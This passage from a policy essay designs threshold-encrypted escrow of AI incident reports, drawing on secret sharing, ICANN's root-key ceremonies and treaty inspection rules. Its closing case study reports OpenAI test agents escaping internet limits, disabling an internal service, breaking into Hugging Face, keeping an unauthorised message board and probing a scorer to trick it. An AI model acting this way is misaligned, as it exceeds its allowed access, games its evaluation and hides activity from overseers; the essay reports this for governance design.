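High thresholds also need more care when the holders create the key. *REACTIVE*, a paper by Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira about the people who hold decryption keys in elections, describes an attack on the basic version of Pedersen's method. The last holder to publish waits for everyone else's numbers, then chooses its own so that it knows the private key matching the joint public key. The other holders' checks catch this only if at least k honest holders make them, where k is the number needed to decrypt. B1 and B2 could therefore rig a four-of-five key together, because only three honest holders would be checking, but they could not rig a three-of-five key. The holders can prevent the attack with little extra work if they all commit to their numbers before anyone reveals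 them, or if they all prove that they know the secrets behind their numbers.

### Rules that do more than count

Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories studied more complicated rules in the 1980s. In *How to (Really) Share a Secret* (1990), he imagines a treaty under which an action needs the consent of two members of a Russian team and two members of an American team, so no number of Russians can act without two Americans.

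Rules like this come from splitting a secret and then splitting the pieces. To require one holder from each bloc and the neutral body, someone splits the private key into three random-looking numbers that add up to it. A1 and A2 each get a copy of the first number, B1 and B2 each get a copy of the second, and N gets the third. Anyone who lacks one of the three numbers learns nothing about the key.

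In the toy example from earlier, the private key was 7 and the shares were modulo 11. The three numbers could be 4 for bloc A, 9 for bloc B and 5 for N, because 4 + 9 + 5 = 18, which is 7 modulo 11. The holders still don't have to rebuild the key. To open the ciphertext (16, 1), A1, B2 and N each raise 16 to their own number modulo 23 and get 9, 8 and 6. The product is 432, which is 18 modulo 23, the same mask as before.

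If the rule required both holders from bloc A, the group would split the 4 again and give A1 and A2 one piece each. For larger teams, it would use Shamir's method inside each one. Simmons' treaty needs a two-part split between the countries, then a two-person threshold within each.

*Electt* (Korinsky, 2020), a design for elections, gets a similar result with layers of encryption. Candidates, observers and servers each form a group with its own key and majority threshold, and every group must remove its layer before anyone can read a vote. The servers hold the last layer, so the candidates and observers must accept or reject the election before they know who won. For incident reports, layers would let each bloc create and manage its own key without a joint ceremony.

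**Weighted shares** give some holders more say than others. Suppose that two states, three institutions, or one state and two institutions should be able to open a report. The designers could give each state three shares and each institution two, and set the threshold at six. One state and one institution would have only five shares, too few to open it. Splitting the key separately among the states and among the institutions would not let one state and two institutions open the report together. Simmons makes this point with a bank vault that either two vice presidents or three senior tellers can open. If the bank splits the combination separately for each rank, one vice president and two tellers cannot open the vault.

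Shamir suggested weighted shares, which give senior people more shares than others. Simmons disliked them because senior people then have more secret material to guard. That burden matters less now that a hardware module can store the shares, but a thief who broke into one state's module would have half the shares needed to decrypt the data.

**A mandatory share for the depositor** means that nobody can open a report without the depositor. The depositor splits the report's AES key into two numbers, seals one to the holders and keeps the other. This fully protects the report against a rogue quorum, but it defeats one of the main reasons for making a deposit, which is to let the holders open the report without the depositor.

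In *Prepositioned Shared Secret and/or Shared Control Schemes*, Simmons describes a missile battery with twelve officers, any two of whom can launch once their commander has sent an activating number. Until then, their shares are useless, even if all twelve officers pool them. The army can hand out the shares in peacetime and needs to send only one short message in a crisis. But if an enemy destroys the headquarters before the message goes out, nobody can launch. Simmons calls this a decapitation attack. Likewise, if an AI company had to activate the shares that unlock its sealed reports, its insolvency would leave nobody able to open them.

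An optional share for the depositor would be pointless, because a depositor who wants others to read its report can send them the text. A sensible compromise may be to require the depositor's share to decrypt the technical layer but not the response layer, which other countries may need in an emergency.

Nested shares can enforce any rule in which adding people to a group that can open a report never removes that ability. *Secret-sharing schemes* (Beimel, 2011) surveys the link between such rules and logical formulas, and *Linear Codes for Secret Sharing* (Fehr, 2025) studies how to build the rules from trees of thresholds. But no arrangement of shares can enforce "any three holders, unless N objects", because the three can ignore N. Giving N time to object requires a procedure, such as a waiting period.

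### Comparing the candidates

The table compares six kinds of holder. Its entries are judgements, since no group of this kind exists to observe.

| Candidate | Independence | Technical skill | Protection from courts | Speed | Main source of pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival states | None from their own bloc | High | Strong abroad, weak at home | Fast if willing | Domestic politics |
| Neutral states | Varies | Varies | Strong abroad, weak at home | Moderate | Trade and security ties |
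| UN bodies | Fairly high | Low in this field | Strongest | Slow | Large member states |
| AI safety institutes | Low if part of a government | Highest | Same as their government's | Fast | Ministers and developers |
| Companies | Low | High | Weak | Fast | Regulators and competitors |
| Professional bodies | Fairly high | High | Weak | Moderate | Employers and funders |

Rival states have to hold shares, because neither bloc is likely to deposit anything in a system the other controls. They also have the staff and secure buildings to guard a share well. But they will vote in their own interest, which is why the neutral holders matter so much.

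A neutral state may be less independent than it looks. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines to more than a hundred governments, partly because Switzerland was neutral. The CIA secretly owned the company from 1970, at first jointly with West German intelligence, and had many of the machines rigged. A depositor should ask which alliances a neutral holder belongs to and who supplies its equipment.

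UN bodies have the best legal protection. A 1946 convention makes the UN's archives and documents inviolable wherever they are, so courts in countries that have joined the convention should not be able to seize a share. However, a UN office would probably have to borrow cryptographers, and large states can pressure it through budgets and appointments.

AI safety institutes would best understand what they were reading, but the UK AI Security Institute, for instance, is part of a government department. If a country appointed both its foreign ministry and its AI institute as key holders, the same cabinet could instruct both, so they should count as one holder for most purposes.

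Companies are the least suitable holders of key shares. A competitor could benefit from details of another developer's failure, and a court can order a company to hand over what it holds. Companies could still supply hardware or help interpret a report after it is opened.

A group with three neutral holders could choose a small state, a UN body and a professional body of engineers. A government that can threaten the small state's exports may have no leverage over the engineers, and the engineers' employers have no leverage over the UN.

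### Who appoints the holders

The best working example of a group of key holders comes from ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates the internet's names and addresses. IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives* lets anyone apply except people from ICANN, its affiliate PTI, or Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone. The ICANN staff who run the root of the domain name system look for integrity, knowledge of the system and geographical diversity, check candidates' backgrounds, and publish the names and countries of those they choose. The holders are unpaid but can claim travel support.

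Rival governments would probably not let one secretariat appoint every key holder. They could instead borrow from international arbitration, in which each side often names one arbitrator and those two pick the third. Each bloc would name its own holders and could strike a limited number of names from a shared list of neutral candidates. Unlimited strikes would let either bloc prevent the system from starting.

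Deciding whether the depositor's own government should be a holder is harder. That government will often already know what the report contains, so its share is mostly useful for blocking an opening. In the five-holder system, if a developer in bloc A makes a deposit and A1 and A2 refuse to help open it, the other three holders must all agree. But few governments would let their companies send dangerous secrets to a group they had no part in. As a holder, the government would also hear about opening requests and could point out mistaken or fraudulent ones.

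Giving the government a share would be reasonable as long as the other holders can form a quorum without it, with at least one holder to spare. An arrangement with five holders and a threshold of three doesn't meet this condition, but one with seven holders and a threshold of four does, because five holders remain if bloc A refuses.

### How ICANN guards the root key

The domain name system turns names such as example.org into network addresses. An extension called DNSSEC adds digital signatures so an attacker can't redirect people by forging an answer. The signatures form a chain with the root key at the top. ICANN keeps this key in hardware security modules at sites in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia.

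Two groups of volunteers help to guard the DNS root zone's key-signing key (KSK). Each site has seven crypto officers, and IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of them to switch on a hardware security module. The smart cards they use stay in safe deposit boxes at the site, and each officer takes home the physical key to one box. All the cards have the same PIN, 11223344, which the policy publishes. Security depends on who can reach the cards, so a secret PIN would add little.

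The second group, seven recovery key share holders, matters only if every module fails. Each has a smart card with one share of the key that protects the backups, and restoring a backup takes five cards. IANA's *Common Questions on Trusted Community Representatives* recommends keeping the card in a safe deposit box at a local bank. Once a year, each holder normally sends in a photograph of the card next to a secret phrase that ICANN supplies. If more than one share is lost, ICANN starts planning to split the recovery key again. Losing two leaves only the five needed to restore a backup.

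According to IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives*, the current recovery holders come from New Zealand, the Czech Republic, Denmark, China, Trinidad and Tobago, and the United States, which has two. The two Americans cannot restore the key by themselves or stop the other five from restoring it. The Chinese holder has served since 2010. This shows that people from rival countries can share custody of a key for years, though they serve as individual engineers and their governments have little reason to fight over it.

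About four times a year, staff and volunteers meet to use the key in a ceremony that typically lasts three to four hours. They follow a script line by line while cameras broadcast it. At IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 63* (2026), in Culpeper on 12 November, they signed the keys for the first quarter of 2027. ICANN has published the annotated script, footage from three cameras and the equipment's logs, so outsiders can check what happened.

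The system had its worst year in 2020. In *Root KSK Management in 2020*, Davies (2020), who runs the IANA team, describes how a safe failed to open on 11 February, the day before a ceremony. A locksmith needed about 20 hours over two days to drill through the lock, and the ceremony took place four days late. The staff worried that the officers, who had flown in from around the world, would have to leave before the safe was open.

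The pandemic stopped the officers from travelling to the April ceremony. Four of the seven sent their credentials to four ICANN employees in Los Angeles and took part by video. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* says only seven people would be in the building. The ceremony produced nine months of signatures instead of three, so that nobody would need to meet again that year. Davies remarks that spreading holders around the world, which is meant to prevent collusion, is the greatest obstacle to recovering from a threat like this.

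One participant in the mailing-list discussion *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony* criticized the plan, asking how ICANN could prove that nothing bad happened after the cameras went off, since its staff would be left with a pile of keys. Numbered seals would help, but the same staff would be signing them.

ICANN's staff can bypass the officers. If the officers can't attend in time and the staff can't get the physical keys, IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) instructs the staff to drill open the deposit boxes and film themselves doing it. So the three-of-seven rule makes misuse hard to hide, but a determined operator could still use the signing key.

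That is good enough for the root key because it is used for signing. Davies says the design is mainly meant to prevent undetected access, and that ICANN can replace the key if it detects an intrusion. A sealed report can't be made secret again once a rival has read it, so the holders of its key shares should keep them in their own countries, beyond the reach of any central staff, as ICANN's recovery holders do. ICANN's timetable is also too slow for opening reports. The policy requires the operator to be able to hold a ceremony at 30 days' notice, and planning for a normal one begins six months ahead.

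Other parts of the system are worth copying, including the public scripts, outside witnesses, tamper-evident bags and yearly inventory. The inventory could be stricter, because a photograph shows that a card exists but not that it works. Each holder of a key share for sealed reports could partially decrypt a harmless test message every month and attach the proof described earlier to show that their share is intact.

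### Keeping shares offline

Attackers anywhere in the world can target a share on a networked computer, and the attacker could be an AI agent. In the Medicare incident described earlier, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of a government service. Someone running many such agents could attack every holder at once and keep trying for months, so the 5% used in the earlier calculations may be too low for shares kept online.

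Storing the shares offline blocks this route. Benaloh and colleagues describe an election at UCLouvain, a Belgian university, in which the organisers removed the hard disks and network hardware from the trustees' laptops. The trustees started the laptops from CDs, created their keys with a short program, saved them on USB sticks, and destroyed the CDs.

A holder of sealed reports could work in a similar way. Staff would carry the request on a USB stick or as a printed code to a disconnected machine. The machine would check the depositor's proof, display the outer notice and wait for two officers to approve. It would then produce the partial decryption and its proof, both small enough to fit in another printed code. The machine needs only the report's short encrypted key, not the report.

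Disconnecting the machines doesn't make the holders independent if they all run the same software. Benaloh and colleagues found that election trustees usually do, and that most press the buttons they are told to press. In Franklin County, Idaho, in 2022, the trustees were ordinary citizens using machines that arrived with the software installed. The election administrator then stored the machines in its safes, along with copies of the keys on thumb drives, so whoever controlled the safes had access to all the keys despite the nominal threshold.

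The administrator had a strong and understandable incentive to keep spare copies of the trustees' keys, because people will blame the organiser if a trustee loses a key and nobody can count the votes. The secretariat of a sealed-report system would feel the same pressure, so the holders should look for hidden copies when they inspect it.

Shared software can easily matter more than the threshold. If there is a 1% chance that the program all five holders use has a back door, that risk is more than eight times the 0.12% chance of a hostile quorum in a three-of-five system. Swiss Post reduces part of this risk for Swiss elections by running its four key-generating machines on four different operating systems, though its own teams appear to run all of them. Rival states would probably distrust each other enough to insist on writing, or at least compiling, their own software, which would improve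 security.

Offline storage slows decryption because someone has to go to a vault, possibly at night. If a holder staffs its vault only during office hours, the delay could last a whole weekend. Holders could keep their shares for a report's response layer in guarded modules, with an officer on call at all hours, and their shares for its technical layer in a vault.

### Refreshing the shares

Some reports may have to stay sealed for decades, which gives a thief time to collect shares one by one. If each share has a 5% chance of being stolen each year, the thief would have about a 75% chance of getting at least three of the five within 20 years.

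Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, in *Proactive Secret Sharing* (1995), proposed that holders regularly replace their shares while leaving the key unchanged:

1. Each holder picks a random polynomial whose value at zero is zero, and privately sends every other holder one point on it.
2. Each holder adds up its points, including one from its own polynomial, and adds the total to its old share.
3. Each holder erases the old share and everything else it used in the calculation.

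In the toy example, the old shares of B1, B2, A1, N and A2 were 2, 3, 10, 1 and 9. Suppose the holders' random polynomials add up to 3x + x². The new shares are then 6, 2, 6, 7 and 5. With their unchanged weights of 10, 9 and 4, B1, B2 and N now get 10×6 + 9×2 + 4×7 = 106, which is still 7 modulo 11. A thief who stole the old shares of B1 and B2 but got into N's vault only after the refresh would get 10×2 + 9×3 + 4×7 = 75, which is 9 modulo 11, so the key wouldn't work.

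The thief therefore has to get three shares between one refresh and the next. If the holders refresh once a year, the 20-year risk falls from 75% to about 2.3%. Herzberg and colleagues suggest refresh periods as short as a day or a week. For offline shares, this would require frequent trips to the vault, so refreshing once or twice a year may be more realistic.

Refreshing the shares helps only if the intruder has gone, because a spy who still controls N's machine will read the new share. Herzberg and colleagues assume that operators can remove an intruder, for instance by rebooting the machine, and that the attacker controls fewer than half of the holders in any one period. Their method also relies on a common clock and on messages that reach everyone immediately. *APSS*, by Zhou, Schneider and Van Renesse, presents a version that tolerates delayed messages, which would suit holders on different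 continents or under attack. *Brief Announcement*, by Dolev, ElDefrawy and colleagues (2016), addresses the case in which most holders are dishonest. This case is relevant to systems such as four of five, which are meant to keep secrets even from three conspirators.

None of these methods helps once a thief has enough shares from the same period. Suppose the thief copies the shares 2, 3 and 1 from B1, B2 and N in a single week. Those shares give the private key, 7, which later refreshes don't change. The holders could create a new key, but this would protect only later reports.

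Rivals also can't prove to each other that they have erased their old shares. A single old share is harmless if the other holders destroyed theirs. But if three holders secretly keep their shares from the same period, they can together decrypt every report sealed under that key, even if the membership later changes.

### Replacing the holders

Governments change, institutions close and people retire, so a system meant to last for decades must be able to pass its shares on. Resharing does this without rebuilding the key. At least k of the old holders each split their own share among the new ones. Each new holder multiplies the pieces it receives by the Lagrange weights and adds them up to get a share of the same key. The group can change its size and threshold at the same time, for example from three of five to four of seven. Shoup's verifiable encryption would let everyone check that the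 old holders had sent out correct pieces.

ICANN replaces its crypto officers gradually. They become eligible for compulsory retirement after five years, but IANA replaces at most one of them for that reason at each ceremony, so experienced people are always present. Recovery holders have no fixed term, and three of the seven have served since 2010.

Replacing holders gradually would also give sealed reports some protection. If three holders left a three-of-five group on the same day and kept their old shares, they could still open everything sealed under the old key. If they left one at a time, with the shares refreshed after each departure, their last shares would come from different periods and could not be combined. This would not stop holders who had kept every share they ever had. Creating a new public key at each change of membership would at least prevent former holders from opening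 new reports.

A group that can replace holders can also expel them. As Benaloh and colleagues explain, it can remove a member by refreshing the shares without that member. In a three-of-five system, B1, B2 and N could refresh without A1 and A2, whose old shares would then be useless with the new ones. The holders' agreement could require a larger majority for expulsion than for opening a report, but cryptography can't enforce that, because any three holders who can open a report can also rebuild the key and split it again among whomever they like.

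## What triggers an opening

Holders have to decide whether a report is worth reading before any of them has read it. AI incident laws have a similar problem. California, New York and Illinois require developers to report deceptive behaviour by a model only if, among other conditions, it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, object that often nobody can judge this without the information the report is supposed to provide. A developer can at least look at its own logs, while the holders have only the outer notice and whatever they can see for themselves.

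### Six possible triggers

The depositor can consent to an opening by signing a request, and the holders then check the signature and decrypt. This trigger matters mainly when the depositor has lost its own copy, for instance because the attack that caused the incident also wiped its servers. A thief with the depositor's signing key could make the same request, and an intruder inside the company's network may well have that key. The holders should therefore confirm the request by telephone with someone they already know. If the company goes bankrupt, an administrator would take over its right to consent and might sell that right to pay the creditors.

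An affected state can petition the holders. In the running example, B1 notices strange traffic in its hospital networks on Thursday and connects it with Monday's "loss of control" notice. B1 would submit the times, the affected systems and any traces the intruder left, and explain why it thinks the two events are related. A state that just wants to read about a rival's model could abuse this process, since it can find strange traffic in some hospital on almost any day. Holders can therefore insist on evidence specific enough to be proved wrong, but good evidence also shows rivals what an honest petitioner's sensors can detect.

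A petition could also keep a government from mistaking an accident for an attack. If B1 suspects that bloc A attacked its hospitals, a report describing a runaway model may be the best evidence that bloc A didn't. It would be more convincing than anything bloc A wrote after B1 complained, because its timestamp would show that it predates the complaint.

Many victims would depend on a government noticing their problem if only states could petition for an opening. When OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki, outside researchers discovered it before the company or the EU's AI Office did, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. A better rule might let anyone take evidence to a national cybersecurity agency, which would then decide whether to petition.

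Holders could also vote to open a report without a petition, relying on their own intelligence. A holder may be unwilling to share its intelligence, so the others would have to take it on trust. Holders could also trade votes. A1 might vote to open a third country's report in return for B1's promise to leave bloc A's reports alone. Even honest holders may be unable to judge a technical question. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, describes an "expertise-authority gap", in which companies and universities have most of the knowledge about advanced AI, but governments have the authority to act in a crisis.

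A measurable trigger leaves less room for dispute. The holders might agree in advance to open matching reports if the same malicious file turned up in ten hospitals in three countries, or if a developer's stolen weights appeared online. But an attacker who wanted to read the reports could plant the file in the hospitals. Easily measured events also tend to come late. Arnold and Llerena note that the American state laws include a category for more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. By that point, a government would almost certainly know that something was wrong without opening a report.

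Ortega's definition of an incident could give holders an earlier trigger for opening a report. Before releasing a model, the developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model doesn't pose certain dangers. An incident would be any event that weakens a claim in that argument. Ortega uses this definition to decide when a developer must notify the government. If a developer had claimed that its model couldn't help a non-expert find and exploit software flaws, evidence that it had done so would be enough to open the report. The criterion would be set before the incident, so neither side could tailor it to what happened. However, the developer writes the claims and would have a reason to make them vague.

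Opening reports on a fixed date requires no judgement. The holders could open every report after, say, ten years, which would also encourage honesty. In the earlier calculation, the penalty for a thin report had to exceed 40 if covert openings were as likely as authorised ones. If a date made an authorised opening certain and a covert one had a 10% chance, a penalty of 22 would be enough. However, a company that doubts it will exist in ten years may not fear the penalty, and the certainty of being read would make companies more tempted to deposit nothing. Dangerous pathogen research might also never be safe to open on schedule.

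The last possibility is to open the data first and justify it afterwards, as hospitals sometimes allow. A doctor who lacks permission to see an unconscious patient's records can override the restriction, and someone later checks whether there was a good reason. *Attribute-based Encryption with Break-glass* (Brucker, Petritsch and Weber, 2010) adds such break-glass access to encryption that lets people decrypt according to their attributes, such as being a doctor on duty. The scheme is intended for health care and disaster management.

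A hospital can discipline a doctor who opens a record without good reason, and one unnecessary look usually does little damage. Neither is true when a rival state reads about a flaw in a developer's defences. Break-glass access therefore suits the response layer, where speed matters most and the contents are less dangerous, but not the technical layer. Even in the response layer, it should require several holders to act together.

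### When opening is worth it

Whichever trigger they use, the holders need a standard for approving an opening. Let p be the probability that reading the report helps, H the harm avoided if it does, and C the harm disclosure would cause. Holders should open the report when pH > C. If H is 100 and C is 10, p must be above 10%.

The outer notices help to estimate p. Suppose three sealed reports have notices that fit the traffic in B1's hospitals, and there is a 60% chance that one of them describes the cause. Each report then has a 20% chance of being the right one. If half of such reports would contain advice that B1 could use in time, p is 10% for each, which is exactly on the borderline. A notice that named the type of system affected might rule out two of the reports and triple p for the third.

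H should include only the benefit that opening the report adds. If B1 could phone the depositor and had a 75% chance of getting the same advice, H would be 25 instead of 100, and the chance of helping needed to justify opening would rise to 40%. C depends on what the holders open. If C is only 2 for the response layer and H is 100, a 2% chance of helping is enough.

These numbers are invented, and real holders would have to guess all three. A bigger problem is that no holder has a reason to apply the rule as written. If bloc B suffers the harm and a developer in bloc A bears the loss from disclosure, B1 would want to open the report for any p above zero. B1 may even gain some of what the developer loses. If the details are worth 5 to bloc B's laboratories, B1 would open the report even if it had no chance of helping bloc B's hospitals.

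Fear of reciprocal openings makes a state less willing to open a report. Suppose that opening this report makes it 30 percentage points more likely that bloc A will later get one of bloc B's reports opened, a loss of 50 for bloc B. B1 then expects to lose 15. It also gains 5 from the details, so it would open the report only if 100p + 5 > 15, which sets its bar at 10%. That is the right bar only by coincidence. A state with a large AI industry would set the bar too high because it has more reports of its own to protect, and a state with no AI developers would set it too low.

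The neutral holder, N, has different incentives from the other holders and is likely to refuse openings too often. If N agrees to an opening and the contents leak, everyone will know, but people who are hurt after a refusal may never learn that the report could have helped.

Charging petitioners for each opening would bring their incentives closer to the rule. If B1 had to pay 10 per opening and had no other motives, it would ask only when p was above 10%. The money should go to a common fund, because a developer who received it could profit from depositing alarming notices with useless sealed data. The charge would deter idle requests, but a major power might still pay it to read about a rival's most capable model.

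Holders could also write down their estimates before each opening and compare them with what they find. If B1 had claimed a 50% chance of finding something useful in each of twenty reports, and only two had helped, the other holders would know to discount the estimate in its next petition. This would take years to work, and serious incidents may be too rare to ever provide enough data.

### How treaties start intrusive measures

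Arms-control and health agreements also set rules for when outsiders may look at something a government would rather keep private, but they differ in what happens if nobody acts.

| Measure | What it takes | Time limit | Has anyone used it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge inspection, Chemical Weapons Convention | Goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council vote to stop it | 12 hours | No |
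| On-site inspection, Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 30 of the 51 Executive Council members must vote for it | 96 hours | No, the treaty is not in force |
| Sharing information without consent, International Health Regulations | The World Health Organization (WHO) decides, if certain conditions hold | None | Rarely |

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member state can request an inspection anywhere on another member state's territory. The council can stop the inspection only if the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope. Neither the requesting state nor the state under inspection takes part in that decision, and the council's deliberations may not delay the inspectors. Stopping an inspection takes 31 of the council's 41 votes, so an absent council member in effect supports the inspection, whereas under the test-ban treaty an absent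 member in effect opposes it.

The convention also tries to discourage misuse. A state requesting an inspection must give the information behind its concern. The inspected state may protect confidential information unrelated to the treaty. Afterwards, the council considers whether the request was an abuse and, if so, whether the requesting state should pay some of the cost.

Despite this favourable voting rule, no state is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the convention came into force in 1997. In the early years the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention but never requested an inspection. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the American-led coalition should have requested one in April 2018 instead of launching airstrikes. States may have held back because a request exposes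 intelligence, invites a request in return, and is embarrassing if the inspectors find nothing. The same deterrents would apply to a petition to open a sealed report, so a voting rule that favours opening would not guarantee that anyone files one.

The nuclear test-ban treaty offers less experience. It can't enter into force until several more states ratify it, including the United States and China, so the council that would vote on inspections doesn't exist yet. Its monitoring network already detects seismic waves, sounds and radioactive particles that might come from a nuclear test. A member could base an inspection request on these readings or on its own technical intelligence. AI has no comparable network, so a petitioner seeking to open sealed data would usually have to rely on its own evidence.

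The health regulations give the decision to an international official instead of a council. WHO normally keeps a government's reports confidential while it assesses the risk. It can share them with other members if it has declared an international emergency, has confirmed that a disease has spread across borders, or finds that control measures are unlikely to work. It must consult the government concerned but doesn't need its consent. WHO can also share what it knows if a government turns down an offer of help and the risk is large enough to justify it. In September 2019 it published what it had heard about suspected Ebola in Tanzania and complained that the government had not shared its test results. This seems to be the closest WHO has come to publicly overriding a government, but it could publish only unofficial reports because it had no access to the records Tanzania was withholding.

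The chemical weapons rule can't fully apply to sealed reports, because decryption needs k holders to act, and a holder who does nothing always counts as a refusal. The holders could promise to send their partial decryptions unless enough of them objected within 12 hours, but nobody could make them keep the promise.

The exclusion of interested parties would be easier to copy. In the previous section's group of seven, each bloc has two holders, three holders are neutral, and decryption takes four shares. If bloc B petitioned to open a report from bloc A, the three neutral holders would decide by majority whether the petition met the rules. If they approved it, bloc B's two holders and two neutral holders would supply the four shares. Bloc B would help decrypt the report but would have no vote on its own petition.

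The two layers could also have different defaults. For the response layer, a duty officer could check a short list of conditions, as WHO does, and the holders would decrypt unless the neutral members objected. Opening the technical layer would require a vote in favor.

### Opening in stages

Before deciding whether to show a sealed report to everyone, holders can let a small panel read one layer and say whether everyone else needs to see it. The holders would encrypt their partial decryptions to the panel's machine.

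The panel makes it reasonable to read reports that are much less likely to help. Suppose a panel reading does 1 unit of expected harm, mostly because a member might leak the contents, and a full disclosure still does 10. If the panel always judges correctly, full disclosure happens only when the report helps, so the expected gain is p(100 − 10) − 1. This is positive when p is above about 1.1%, compared with 10% without the panel.

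If the panel takes a day, however, and the benefit falls from 100 to 80 in the meantime, the panel's expected gain is 70p − 1, compared with 100p − 10 for opening the report to everyone immediately. The panel is then the better choice only when p is below 30%. Above that, the holders should open the report without waiting for the panel.

The panel might have one engineer from each bloc and one or more neutral ones. They would read the response layer on a disconnected machine and answer a few fixed questions: whether the report concerns the event in the petition, whether anyone is still in danger, and whether it contains advice that would help. Fixed questions limit how much the answers reveal. If the panel could write a summary in its own words, an engineer under pressure from home could put the secret in it.

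Outsiders have already reviewed sensitive AI incident data in a similar way. After the Hugging Face intrusion described below, OpenAI gave two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, about 1,300 transcripts of its agents' activity, including their private reasoning. They then published a 91-page analysis (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI chose the reviewers and asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, whereas holders would need a panel that the depositor had not chosen. But the review shows that a few outsiders can read a large, sensitive record and publish useful conclusions without releasing the whole record.

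After the panel has answered, different people need different parts of the report. The table gives one possible set of rules.

| Reader | May read | May copy | May pass on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | Response layer, and the technical layer after a second vote | No | Answers to the fixed questions |
| Defenders in the affected state | Containment advice and indicators of compromise | Yes | To operators of affected systems |
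| Maker of a flawed product | The part describing the flaw | Yes | The fix, but not the flaw |
| Other holders | The panel's answers | Yes | To their own governments |
| Public | The outer notice and the fact of the opening | Yes | Freely |

The product's maker is easy to forget. It may be in a third country and have no connection to the depositor or the victim, but it is often the only organisation that can fix the flaw for everyone. OpenAI's agents found and exploited flaws in a piece of software, and OpenAI reported those flaws to the software's maker.

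Rules on passing on information can also be too strict. Arnold and Llerena criticise American state laws that restrict sharing what a state learns about developers' internal use of AI, because the information may end up with an agency that can't act on it. They point to Article 78(5) of the EU's AI Act as a better model, since it allows information to be shared with countries outside the EU that have signed a confidentiality agreement. Holders of sealed reports would need similar agreements before the first emergency, because there won't be time to negotiate them during one.

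Cryptography can't enforce these limits, and a defender who recognises an attack from its indicators may be able to work out the method. The panel should therefore read the technical layer only if the response layer leaves an important question unanswered.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion but not who was behind it, and five days passed between its public disclosure and OpenAI's. A sealed-report system is meant for such situations, so the case is a useful test of the triggers.

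The table follows OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report that OpenAI published with it.

| Date | What happened | What OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training got round limits on internet access | An internal team saw some of this |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert | Staff traced it to a cybersecurity test and let the test continue |
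| 5 July | OpenAI opened a security incident after agents disabled an internal service | Its leaders did not yet understand what the agents had been doing |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nothing about the intrusion |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion | No known connection with its own agents |
| 17 July | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its data was affected | Still no known connection |
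| 19 July | Another alert led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests | Its agents had attacked its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face compared notes | Its agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its involvement | Its agents were responsible |

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* counts from the start of the intrusion on 11 July. For most of that time, OpenAI didn't know it was connected to the intrusion, and it found out almost by accident. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials that OpenAI had found during its investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because the intruder had used them.

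No sealed-report system existed, so the rest of this case is counterfactual. It depends mostly on when OpenAI would have made a deposit.

If OpenAI had waited until the alert of 19 July, sealing the report would not have helped. The EU timetable allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, so the deposit might have arrived on 24 July, three days after OpenAI's public statement. Under Ortega's 24-hour limit, it would have arrived by 20 July, the day the companies made the connection anyway.

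OpenAI could have made a deposit on 5 July, when it opened its internal incident. The outer notice might have read "5 July, loss of control, low severity", with a contact. On 16 July, Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous system of AI agents had attacked it, and that it did not know which model was behind them. It had also reported the incident to the police. Hugging Face would have learned from the notice that a developer had recently had trouble controlling a model. This would not have shown that the two events were connected, but it would have been an obvious lead because so few developers were capable of causing such an incident.

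If only states could petition, Hugging Face would have had to persuade the US government to do so. That government had authority over both companies and could have asked OpenAI directly. Another country would have needed evidence that the intrusion affected its own people, and Hugging Face was still checking whether the intruder had reached any customer data.

Suppose someone had petitioned on 16 July anyway. If the holders had taken a day to check the evidence, allowed 12 hours for objections and given a panel another 12 to read the response layer, they would have had an answer on 18 July, two days before the companies made the connection and three days before OpenAI's announcement.

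The answer might not have been very useful. A report sealed on 5 July could not have mentioned Hugging Face, because the intrusion had not happened yet. It would have described agents taking over an internal service during a cybersecurity test, and the panel would have had to notice its resemblance to the intrusion. It would probably have left out the agents' unauthorised message board, whose importance was not clear to the people leading the response. Even on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that the models had broken in to steal the answers to their test. Forlini reports that METR and Redwood Research later found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it.

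A telephone call could have been quicker than opening a sealed report. On 20 July, Hugging Face told OpenAI that the name of an OpenAI server had appeared in its investigation. The published accounts don't say when Hugging Face first noticed the name. If it already had the name on 17 July, when OpenAI got in touch as a customer, one question could have settled the matter that day. A notice that listed a contact would have made that question more likely, whether or not anyone opened the report.

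Earlier identification would also have done less for Hugging Face than for OpenAI. Hugging Face had already ended the attack on its systems before disclosing it. OpenAI's agents kept attacking OpenAI's internal network until 19 July, when they gained administrator access to a research cluster. Identification on 18 July might have prevented that. It would also have given OpenAI an earlier chance to warn the owners of accounts the agents had used on other services.

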